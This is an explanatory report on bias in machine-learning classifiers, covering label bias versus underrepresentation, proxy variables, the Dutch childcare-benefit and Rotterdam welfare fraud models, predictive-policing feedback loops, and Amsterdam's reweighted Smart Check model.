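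The researchers set aside part of each dataset for testing and left it unaltered. They introduced one of two kinds of bias into the rest, which they used to train and tune the models. To create underrepresentation, they removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group. To create label bias, they relabelled 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the people in that group who had a good outcome, such as a high income, as having the bad one. They repeated every experiment ten times.

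Their main measure was the gap in equal opportunity, the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. In the original Adult data, the model recognised 61 per cent of the men with high incomes and 53 per cent of the women, a gap of 0.08. The table shows the average gap for each dataset, using logistic regression (a simple statistical model) for tabular data and neural networks for images. The last column is the AUC for predicting the protected attribute from the other inputs.

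| Task and attribute | Original data | Group absent from training | 20% of good labels changed | All good labels changed | AUC for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income (Adult), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime in US communities, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
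| Employment (Folktables), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk (German), age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing a group from the training data barely changed the gap in most rows and seemed to narrow it in two. Changing labels did far more harm. When the researchers changed the labels of a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult dataset, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. When they changed all of them, it rose to 0.55, because the model recognised only 5 per cent of high-earning women but still recognised 60 per cent of high-earning men.

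The mislabeling was hard to detect from the model's overall accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of high earners and the share of low earners that the model classified correctly. It fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 when all the high-earning women in the training data were mislabeled, and even that drop was visible only because the test labels were unaltered.

### Why strong proxies make biased labels worse

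The AUC for the protected attribute is above 0.9 in only four rows: the chest X-rays and the three rows with the largest gaps after all the labels had changed. The AUC is high in Adult because one column gives each person's relationship to the head of the household, and its values include "Husband" and "Wife".

Suppose a group of people with the same education and working week contains equal numbers of men and women, and 60 per cent of each sex earn more than $50,000. Somebody then relabels a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, so the recorded share among women falls to 48 per cent. If the inputs reveal nothing about sex, the model can learn only the average for the whole group, 54 per cent. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, it still predicts a high income for both sexes. If the inputs reveal sex, the model learns 60 per cent for men and 48 per cent for women, and predicts a low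 income for all the women.

When proxies are weak, biased labels for one group still do harm, but the harm spreads to both groups. In the COMPAS data, where race is harder to infer, changing all the good labels of Black defendants left the gap between the groups almost unchanged. The gap alone would not have revealed how much worse the model became at recognising people who would not reoffend. Its success rate fell from 68 to 7 per cent for Black defendants and from 85 to 22 per cent for white defendants.

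Ceccon and colleagues also removed the inputs most closely related to the protected attribute, one by one. As the AUC for the attribute fell, changing labels had less effect on the gap. That effect shrank much more in Adult than in Folktables, which had only weak proxies to begin with.

### How far does the result reach?

The finding about underrepresentation has clear exceptions. In Adult, the gap for sex rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when all women were removed from the training data, but only to 0.09 when a fifth of them remained. With a random forest, a more flexible kind of model, removing all women raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.30. One possible reason is that a model trained only on men has hardly any examples of "Wife" and cannot learn how that value relates to income. The gap for chest X-rays also rose, from 0.01 to 0.06.

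A group's absence from the training data does little harm when the pattern the model learns from other people also holds for that group. This is plausible for education and income, but less so for face recognition, where a model must learn to tell members of a group apart. None of the seven datasets tests that task, so the experiment does not contradict the findings about missing faces. However, Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work on chest X-rays, which found that underrepresentation alone did not explain racial gaps in diagnosis.

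Ceccon and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their test data is a random sample they did not alter. The COMPAS test labels still record arrests instead of crimes, so the experiment measures the effect of adding bias to whatever was already there. The researchers also chose at random which labels to change, whereas a prejudiced recruiter might be harder on some women than others. The comparison between faults depends on how much of each was added, and nobody knows whether a 20 per cent rate of wrong labels is typical of real hiring data.

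When 20 per cent of the disadvantaged group's good labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight rows than including it. In most of those six, however, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. It was clearest for marital status in the Adult dataset, where leaving the group out reduced the gap by 0.13. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise developers with little reliable data about a group to save it for testing, and to compare several possible target variables before choosing one.

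### When to remove a proxy

Removing a proxy helps most when the labels are biased and the input has little to do with the job. The word "women's" on a résumé is a good candidate for removal, and Amazon's engineers were right to neutralise it, though other words could take its place. Distorting the data can also work when nobody can identify the proxies. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, stretched and otherwise distorted chest X-rays before training. Their models became worse at recognising race, age and sex but still detected disease well. Differences in error rates shrank by 22 per cent between the sexes, 14 per cent between age groups and 5 per cent between racial groups.

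Many proxies also carry legitimate information. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes "suppression", which removes the protected attribute and everything closely correlated with it, but notes that group membership can be useful to a model. In the COMPAS case, for instance, a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. In Californian census data, Sharma found that people without a high-school diploma were about two and a half times as likely as the average person to belong to one small racial category, but deleting education lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887.

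Parasurama and Sedoc found that they could remove gendered words from résumés until the AUC for predicting sex fell to about 0.7 before a screening model began to perform worse. But they did not retrain the model that guessed sex after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found clues in the remaining words. They also judged the screening model by how well it predicted which applicants the firms had called back. If recruiters favoured men, part of the drop in performance came from copying that preference less faithfully.

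Sharma suggests adjusting an input instead of deleting it. For example, a lender could cap the length of an applicant's credit history so that it reveals less about age but still separates new borrowers from experienced ones. Sharma's general method trains a model to make these adjustments. One version removed most of the link between education and the racial category and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that education had added. But the method treats one input at a time, so the remaining inputs may still reveal the group together, as the school and the applicant's age did.

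European law may leave an employer less room to weigh accuracy against discrimination. Weerts and colleagues explain that direct discrimination, the EU's counterpart of disparate treatment, does not require intent and can include the use of a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. In a British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The courts treated the rule as direct discrimination against men aged 60 to 64, although it never mentioned sex. Judges have not settled how close the link must be, or how many inputs they would consider in combination. But once a claimant has shown such a link and that the criterion significantly influenced the decision, the employer generally cannot defend the criterion by showing that it predicts well. The EU's highest court similarly ruled that insurers could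 not base premiums on sex, even though sex helps to predict claims.

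## Dutch benefit-fraud models: secret criteria and feedback loops

The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check. Amazon's models inferred an applicant's sex from other words on the résumé, but the tax authority gave this model each applicant's citizenship directly, which a regulator established only seven years later. The model was part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and made many of them repay everything they had received.

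The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96 per cent for families on low incomes. The state pays it in advance, works out the correct amount later and reclaims any excess. In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported that about 583,000 households received it.

### How the childcare model chose whom to check

The Dutch finance ministry described the model in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model gave every new claim and every change to an existing one a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. The authority selected claims for rent benefit in the same way.

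Staff built the model from past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The better an indicator separated the two, the more weight it received. For example, errors were more common among parents who paid only a small contribution of their own, so a small contribution raised the score. The results of new checks then went back into the training data, along with some claims the authority had chosen at random, and the weights changed.

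One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". People with Dutch and another nationality counted as "yes", and a "no" raised the score. The ministry says it included the indicator because of a 2013 fraud case involving Bulgarians and because, in the staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator that same year. After hearing the authority's explanation, he concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects.

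The model also used the time since a person had received a Dutch citizen service number. According to its documentation, this was meant to show how long someone had been in the country, which makes it a proxy for nationality. Ministerie van Financiën (2022) first pointed out that link to parliament in April 2022, more than two years after the model went out of use.

Deleting the citizenship indicator would probably have changed few selections. Between 2014 and 2019, officials checked roughly 79,000 people's claims for either benefit because of the model. The ministry compared these people with all recipients and found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those checked. The people selected differed from other recipients on many indicators at once, so most would still have been in the highest-risk group if a single indicator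 had been different.

### What officials and parents could see

The officials who checked a claim saw neither its score nor the reason for its selection. Hiding the score might have stopped them from presuming guilt, but it also meant they could not notice that citizenship was raising the scores.

Parents knew even less. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority did not tell them that an algorithm had selected their claim, and it often refused to say which document was missing or what it thought was false. European data protection law gave them little help, because it gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only if the decision is fully automated. On Amnesty's reading, this right covered parents whose low-risk claims the computer approved, but not parents whose claims it sent to an official for checking.

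The first signs of discrimination came from outside the tax authority. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that one of the authority's spreadsheets listed parents' second nationalities, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. A nursery in Almere complained after the authority stopped benefits for half its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin. The spreadsheet helped prompt the regulator's investigation, which uncovered the citizenship indicator in July 2020. The spreadsheet could not have exposed the model by itself, because the model ignored second nationalities.

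### What the investigations concluded

The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory because less intrusive methods were available. The government apologised (Tweede Kamer, 2020). In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. In 2021 the authority imposed fines totalling €2.75 million. The decision covers the use of nationality in the childcare model from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and the storage of Dutch people's second nationalities until June 2020.

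Amnesty International went further than the regulator and called the model racial profiling. The government replied that looking at citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That defence was weak, because not having Dutch citizenship raised a person's score, and the ministry itself accepted in a 2022 letter that people without Dutch nationality were more likely to be checked.

Amnesty also concluded that racial prejudice had motivated the authority. The model alone is poor evidence of this, because it treated a Swede and a Ghanaian alike. Officials' manual work provides stronger evidence. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. They also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

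### How much of the harm came from the model

Officials, not the model, decided who was entitled to the benefit, and they applied the rules very strictly. If a mother received €10,000 in a year and paid all but €200 of her own contribution, the authority could reclaim the whole €10,000. If someone labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, officials automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out paying in instalments. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection covered its own costs, which rewarded large recoveries whether or not the accusations were right.

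These rules would have ruined families over small mistakes even if the authority had selected claims by lottery, although the families affected would have been a more even mix of Dutch and non-Dutch. Under milder rules, selection by the model would have meant paperwork and a sometimes serious delay. The ministry says new applicants could wait several months for their first payment, and that officials sometimes cut a benefit wrongly because the office had failed to record documents properly.

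The model did not select every victim, since officials also opened group investigations after tips and database searches. In December 2021 the government told parliament that these investigations had not used the model. Four months later it corrected this, saying that a screening team had added the model's risk scores to its assessments and could pass them on to the group investigators. Nobody has established how many families lost money because of a score.

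### Inside Rotterdam's welfare model

Outsiders have never been able to run the childcare model. They know far more about a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to look for fraud among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with the magazine *WIRED*, spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the finished model and other documents. It asked dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam agreed to share this material. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but later included the data by accident in a file of charts.

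The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out how many people lived there.

The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and psychological problems. About 20 concerned language, such as whether someone had passed the required Dutch test. Others recorded caseworkers' judgements of a person's attitude, appearance or ability to cope with setbacks. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) points out that hardly any of the inputs have a direct causal link to fraud, and that the amount of welfare a person received was not among them. Some inputs counted good excuses against people, such as a medical exemption from applying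 for jobs, which was the thirteenth most important input.

Rotterdam used a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree gives a person a number based on the answers to up to nine questions, such as "Is this person a woman?" The software builds 500 trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It then adds up their numbers and rescales the sum to between 0 and 1 to get the risk score. The effect of any one trait therefore depends on the others, and nobody can read the model as a list of rules.

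To see what a trait did, the reporters made two copies of the training data. In one they changed everybody into a man and in the other everybody into a woman, left the rest alone, and ran both copies through the model. They counted a person as flagged if the score would have been among the highest tenth in the original data. They did the same for other traits and for combinations:

| First version of each person | Second version | How much more often the model flagged the first |
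|---|---|---|
| Woman | Man | 1.25 times |
| Has not passed the Dutch requirement | Passed it 720 days ago | More than 1.5 times |
| Poor Dutch on all language inputs | Good Dutch on all of them | About 2.2 times |
| Mother with money problems | Man with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

Swapping traits in this way separates the effect of one trait from the effects of others that tend to accompany it. In the original data, parents appeared among the flagged people 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. When the reporters gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the excess came from other traits that parents share. By contrast, other traits partly hid the penalty for women, whose average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the original data but almost 0.02 higher when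 only sex differed. Some of the altered profiles were implausible, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler, but tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

These tests show that the model treated people differently because of their sex and how well they spoke Dutch. They do not show whether women or people who spoke Dutch poorly broke the rules more often, which was the central question in the COMPAS dispute. To find out, the reporters would have needed each person's label, "fraud" or "no fraud", but the city withheld the labels.

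### Accuracy and the city's response

Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. In a random sample of recipients, 21 per cent had broken a rule, whether deliberately or by accident. If the model kept its advantage among all recipients, about 32 of every 100 people it selected would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have been investigated despite breaking none. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the results for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is slightly too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the improvement is small for such an intrusive system.

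The training data poorly represented the people the model scored. About half of the training cases were violations, compared with 21 per cent in the random sample. People under 27 made up nearly 7 per cent of recipients, so a representative training set of the same size would have included about 880 of them, but the actual one included only 52. Yet age was by far the most important input, and being young raised the score.

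The city accepted the main findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021. It now considered the language inputs an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it added that some Dutch-born residents also read poorly. It also said no such model could be completely free of bias. The city confirmed that nobody had used the code's built-in check for overrepresented groups.

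The 2021 round of changes shows how hard the repair was. According to the list that van Schie and colleagues reproduce, the city removed sex and several language inputs but kept the number of children and a mother's age at the birth of her first child. That age reveals sex almost as plainly as the deleted input. Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone who knew the history of Dutch suspicion towards single and migrant mothers could have spotted the problem from the list of inputs, before the model scored anyone. Amsterdam later built its own model with far more attention to bias.

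### Fraud is on record only where someone looked

The labels cover only people the city has investigated, since it cannot otherwise learn whether someone has broken a rule. Choosing different inputs cannot fix this weakness, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In the past, Rotterdam investigated some people as part of a random sample and others because of anonymous tips, and it ran "theme" investigations of whole categories, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

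Lighthouse Reports describes how such a mixture can mislead a model even if no investigator is prejudiced. Suppose 20 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men break a rule. A random check finds a violation 20 per cent of the time, and a check after a tip does so 40 per cent of the time. The city investigates 400 people of each sex, but neighbours report women more often:

| | Checks after a tip | Random checks | Violations found | Share of checks |
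|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 300 | 100 | 120 + 20 = 140 | 35% |
| Men | 100 | 300 | 40 + 60 = 100 | 25% |

Every label in this file is correct, and the sexes are equally represented. A model trained on it would still rate women as higher risk, because the file does not separate how people behave from how the city came to investigate them.

### How patrols confirm their own records

If the model then selects who is investigated next, this creates a feedback loop. Researchers have studied such loops mostly in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol.

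Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea on Oakland, California, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran police records of drug crimes through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. For comparison, they used a national health survey to estimate where people used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread across much of the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income areas, and the algorithm would have sent patrols back to those areas. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added those incidents to the records, the algorithm assigned a higher probability of crime to the places it had already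 targeted. This simulation does not show that Oakland's police behaved this way.

A small example shows why the loop does not correct itself. Two areas, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but because of past policing, the records show 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. Each day the police send one patrol to the area with the higher count, and it records one incident there. On the first day the patrol goes to A, the count becomes 61 to 40, and it goes to A on every later day too. Since the police record no new incidents in B, they never find out that it has just as much crime.

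The police could instead choose the area by lot, with chances that match the records. A then gets the patrol with a probability of 0.6, so on average its count grows by 0.6 and B's by 0.4. A's expected share the next day is

(60 + 0.6) ÷ (100 + 1) = 0.6,

which is what it was before. The same holds for any two counts a and b:

(a + a/(a + b)) ÷ (a + b + 1) = a/(a + b).

| | Always to the higher count | In proportion to the counts (average) |
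|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 : 40 | 60 : 40 |
| After 100 patrols | 160 : 40 | 120 : 80 |
| After 1,000 patrols | 1,060 : 40 | 660 : 440 |
| A's final share | 96% | 60% |

In any single run, the share moves up or down by chance at first and then settles, most often between 50 and 70 per cent, with nothing to correct it towards the true value of 50.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this process as an urn. The urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by area. The police draw a ball and patrol its area. If they find a crime, they put the ball back with another of the same colour. The result is worse when the areas have different amounts of crime. If A has only slightly more crime than B, A's share of the patrols gradually approaches 100 per cent.

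### Corrections, and what victims' reports change

Ensign and colleagues propose discounting the incidents that patrols find in the places where the model already sends them most. When a patrol finds a crime in A, the police record it only with a probability equal to B's share of recorded incidents, and a crime found in B is recorded with a probability equal to A's share. With counts of 60 and 40, A gains 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 incidents a day on average, and B gains 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The new records reflect the equal crime rates, and after 1,000 patrols A's share has fallen to about 52 per cent. The method works only if the police know which incidents came from the model's own patrols, and their files don't always record that.

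Random checks are simpler. If the police send one patrol in ten to an area chosen by a fair lottery and estimate crime from those patrols alone, earlier records cannot influence the estimate. The drawback is that some patrols go where the police expect to find little crime.

A common objection is that police learn of many crimes from victims, wherever the patrols are. PredPol's software was mainly for offences such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, while Lum and Isaac chose drug crimes, which victims seldom report. Suppose victims report 10 incidents a month in each area and patrols find another 10 in total. If patrols are divided in proportion to the counts, A gains 16 in the first month and B gains 14, so A's share falls from 60 to 58 per cent and continues towards 50. If patrols always go to the area with the higher count, A gains 20 a month and B gains 10, so A's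 share approaches 67 per cent rather than 100. The objection is largely right for proportional patrols, but when patrols always follow the higher count, victims' reports only limit the skew.

It also assumes that victims in both areas are equally willing to call the police. *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines this with a simulation based on surveys of crime victims in Bogotá. In the simulation, software that used only victims' reports overlooked some high-crime districts where few victims reported, and sent patrols to districts with less crime but more reporting.

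The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018). Officers patrolled places chosen by an algorithm on some days and by police analysts on others. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. The trial suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have relied on the same uneven records.

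### Do benefit models run away in the same manner?

The urn describes benefit checks less well than patrols, because a benefit office also records the checks that find nothing. Suppose it checks 600 non-Dutch and 400 Dutch claimants, and 20 per cent of each group have made an error. It finds 120 errors among the non-Dutch claimants and 80 among the Dutch, but the error rate is the same. Nothing in these results would lead a model that learns from rates to keep selecting non-Dutch claimants more often.

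Something like this seems to have happened in the childcare model. The ministry says the citizenship indicator lost influence over the years as the model received more examples of correct claims by people without Dutch nationality. The authority dropped it from the model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted much. Better help for applicants, including help in other languages, may also have reduced their errors. But the correction took five years, and during that time the indicator led to extra checks on people who had done nothing wrong.

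This self-correction works in only one direction. Checks will reveal the mistake if a model wrongly gives a group high scores, but a group with wrongly low scores goes unchecked, so its errors stay unknown unless the office also checks some people at random. The correction also depends on accurate labels. When the authority lost a parent's documents and then recorded her claim as incorrect, the model learned from the authority's error.

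### Dutch systems since the scandal

Later cases suggest that the childcare model was not an isolated failure. The student finance agency DUO checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home really lived away, and it selected students with a migration background more often. Van Schie and colleagues cite lawyers who reported that 97 per cent of their 397 accused student clients had a migration background, though people who hire a lawyer are not a random sample. DUO apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination. The Dutch police have used a crime prediction system nationally since 2017. They removed the share of "non-Western" residents from its inputs before the national launch, but the system still learned from past crime reports.

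Human decisions remain a source of biased labels. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. Agencies in other countries, including Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia, still use algorithms that appear to flag some groups disproportionately, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*

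In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination called for an end to the government's current data-driven profiling. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme's *Principes voor profilering* (2026) argues that the data reflect past selective checks, and recommends checking either everybody or a random sample. Sennay Ghebreab, the professor who co-chaired the inquiry, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that research shows random sampling to be at least as effective. But by the figures in Rotterdam's evaluation, 1,000 random checks would find about 210 violations, while 1,000 checks chosen by the model would find about 315. On those figures, random sampling would find about 105 fewer violations per 1,000 checks, which a city might reasonably accept to avoid the discrimination.

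The government has been slow to make checks on its own systems compulsory. That same month the home affairs minister refused to require public bodies to use the commission's discrimination test, according to DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026). Listing systems in the national register of algorithms is also voluntary. In December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the benefits office was still using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The office uses it to offer these parents a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 had accepted help by June 2024. But in 2025 the national audit office found that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes, so what parents told their advisers might be used against them.

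An audit for discrimination needs data on people's origins, which privacy law restricts. This legal obstacle became smaller in September 2026, when the data protection authority accepted that the tax authority may use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination, as Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*.

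## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

In 2019, while Rotterdam was still using its own welfare fraud model, Amsterdam began designing one that was meant to treat groups equally. The city tested the model, called Smart Check, corrected the bias it found, and tried the corrected version on real applicants in 2023. It abandoned the model after the trial, in which Smart Check wrongly flagged different groups from before and was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications.

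Outsiders can follow each step because the city was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how officials answered a records request in January 2023 by immediately handing over code and documents. Privacy law barred them from releasing applicants' records, so the reporters, who worked with *MIT Technology Review* and a Dutch newspaper, wrote tests for city staff to run and got back totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Such access is still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence about how such systems behave once officials use them.

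### What the city built

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city finds no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished *MIT Technology Review* article. The city's model, Smart Check, would take over the caseworker's first reading. The city wanted it to flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it flagged. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city forecast that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and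 save €2.4 million a year.

The team chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input. Each curve shows how much an applicant's value adds to the score, and the model sums these amounts, so staff can see what raised a score. In Rotterdam's model, by contrast, the effect of each trait depended on many others. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

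The model used 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes because they are linked to ethnic background. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether staff had judged the case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective.

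The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and, in response to its comments, reduced the number of inputs and removed age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

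### Which wrongful flags should be equal?

The city had to decide what equal treatment meant before it could test for it. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
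| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse in the first three rows, but the last row shows that flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the measure in the last row because it thought this reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

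Even if the two groups had been equal on the city's measure, innocent people would have faced unequal risks. In these data, 53 per cent of Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with only 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants (the second row divided by the third). If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 26 per cent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed none. All these figures also depend on staff's judgement of who needed investigating.

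In May 2022 the team ran the model on applications from the previous year, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

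That same month the city published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for its staff. It warns that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use age, gender or nationality, so the differences must have come through proxies.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes for comparison, which developers seldom do. The caseworkers were biased too, but they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

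### How reweighting works

The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which changes how much each past case counts. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a survey of 341 publications, trace the method to a 2009 paper by Toon Calders and colleagues. The standard weight for a case from group s with label y is

w(s,y) = P(s) × P(y) ÷ P(s,y),

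where P(s) is the group's share of all cases, P(y) is the label's share, and P(s,y) is the share of cases that have both. The weight is the number of such cases there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the number there really are.

Suppose a city has 1,000 files, 400 from group A and 600 from group B. Past staff flagged 200 files from A and 150 from B, so 35 per cent of all files are flagged. The weight for flagged files from A is 0.4 × 0.35 ÷ 0.2 = 0.7.

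| | Files | Weight | Weighted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 200 | 0.7 | 140 |
| A, not flagged | 200 | 1.3 | 260 |
| B, flagged | 150 | 1.4 | 210 |
| B, not flagged | 450 | 0.87 | 390 |

Staff had flagged 50 per cent of A's files and 25 per cent of B's. After weighting, the rate is 35 per cent in both (140 of 400 and 210 of 600). During training, a mistake on a flagged file from B now counts twice as much as one on a flagged file from A. Treating traits common in group A as warning signs therefore does less to reduce the model's training error.

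Amsterdam's weights ran in the same direction. Among people whom staff had judged worth investigating, the city gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among everyone else. Lighthouse Reports does not give the size of the weights, so it is unclear whether the city used the standard formula. That formula makes the labels in the training data equally common in each group, but the city wanted the model's decisions to have equal false positive shares across groups. Weighting old files cannot guarantee that, so the team had to test whether the weights had worked.

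Reweighting doesn't change the labels, so whether it makes a model fairer depends on why the labels differ between groups. If investigators were too suspicious of group A, giving A's flagged files less weight offsets part of their error. But if people in A really made more mistakes on their forms, perhaps because of the language, reweighting makes the model underestimate how often they did. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds in simulations that the method can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the predicted outcome is more common, but that it may correct harm when the labels miss more of one group's true cases.

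In Amsterdam the correction seemed to succeed. On the same test applications, the reweighted model had almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals. The bias against men remained, since the city had not tried to correct it. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely to be flagged than other applicants who had done nothing wrong, and the reporters found that the correction widened this gap. The city had not checked how the model treated people with children. The share of flags that were wrong also became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute had made this kind of conflict between fairness measures famous.

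### Changing the training or the decisions

Reweighting belongs to the first of three families of repair, which Hort and colleagues call pre-processing because it changes the data before training. The second, in-processing, changes the training itself. One such method adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity that training minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups.

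Somebody has to choose λ, which sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for equality. Suppose one version of a model gets 20 per cent of cases wrong and has a gap of 10 points, while another gets 22 per cent wrong and has a gap of 2. With λ = 0.1, the totals (error plus λ times the gap) are 21 and 22.2, so training selects the first version. With λ = 0.5, they are 25 and 23, so it selects the second.

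Post-processing changes a finished model or its decisions without changing how the model was trained. One method, reject option, changes only decisions near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. Smart Check's cut-off was 0.56, so the city could have cleared people with a non-Western nationality who scored between 0.50 and 0.62 and investigated everyone else in that range. The method needs no access to the training data, so an organisation could apply it to a model it had bought. But it treats two people with the same score differently because of their nationality, which is a clear case of disparate treatment.

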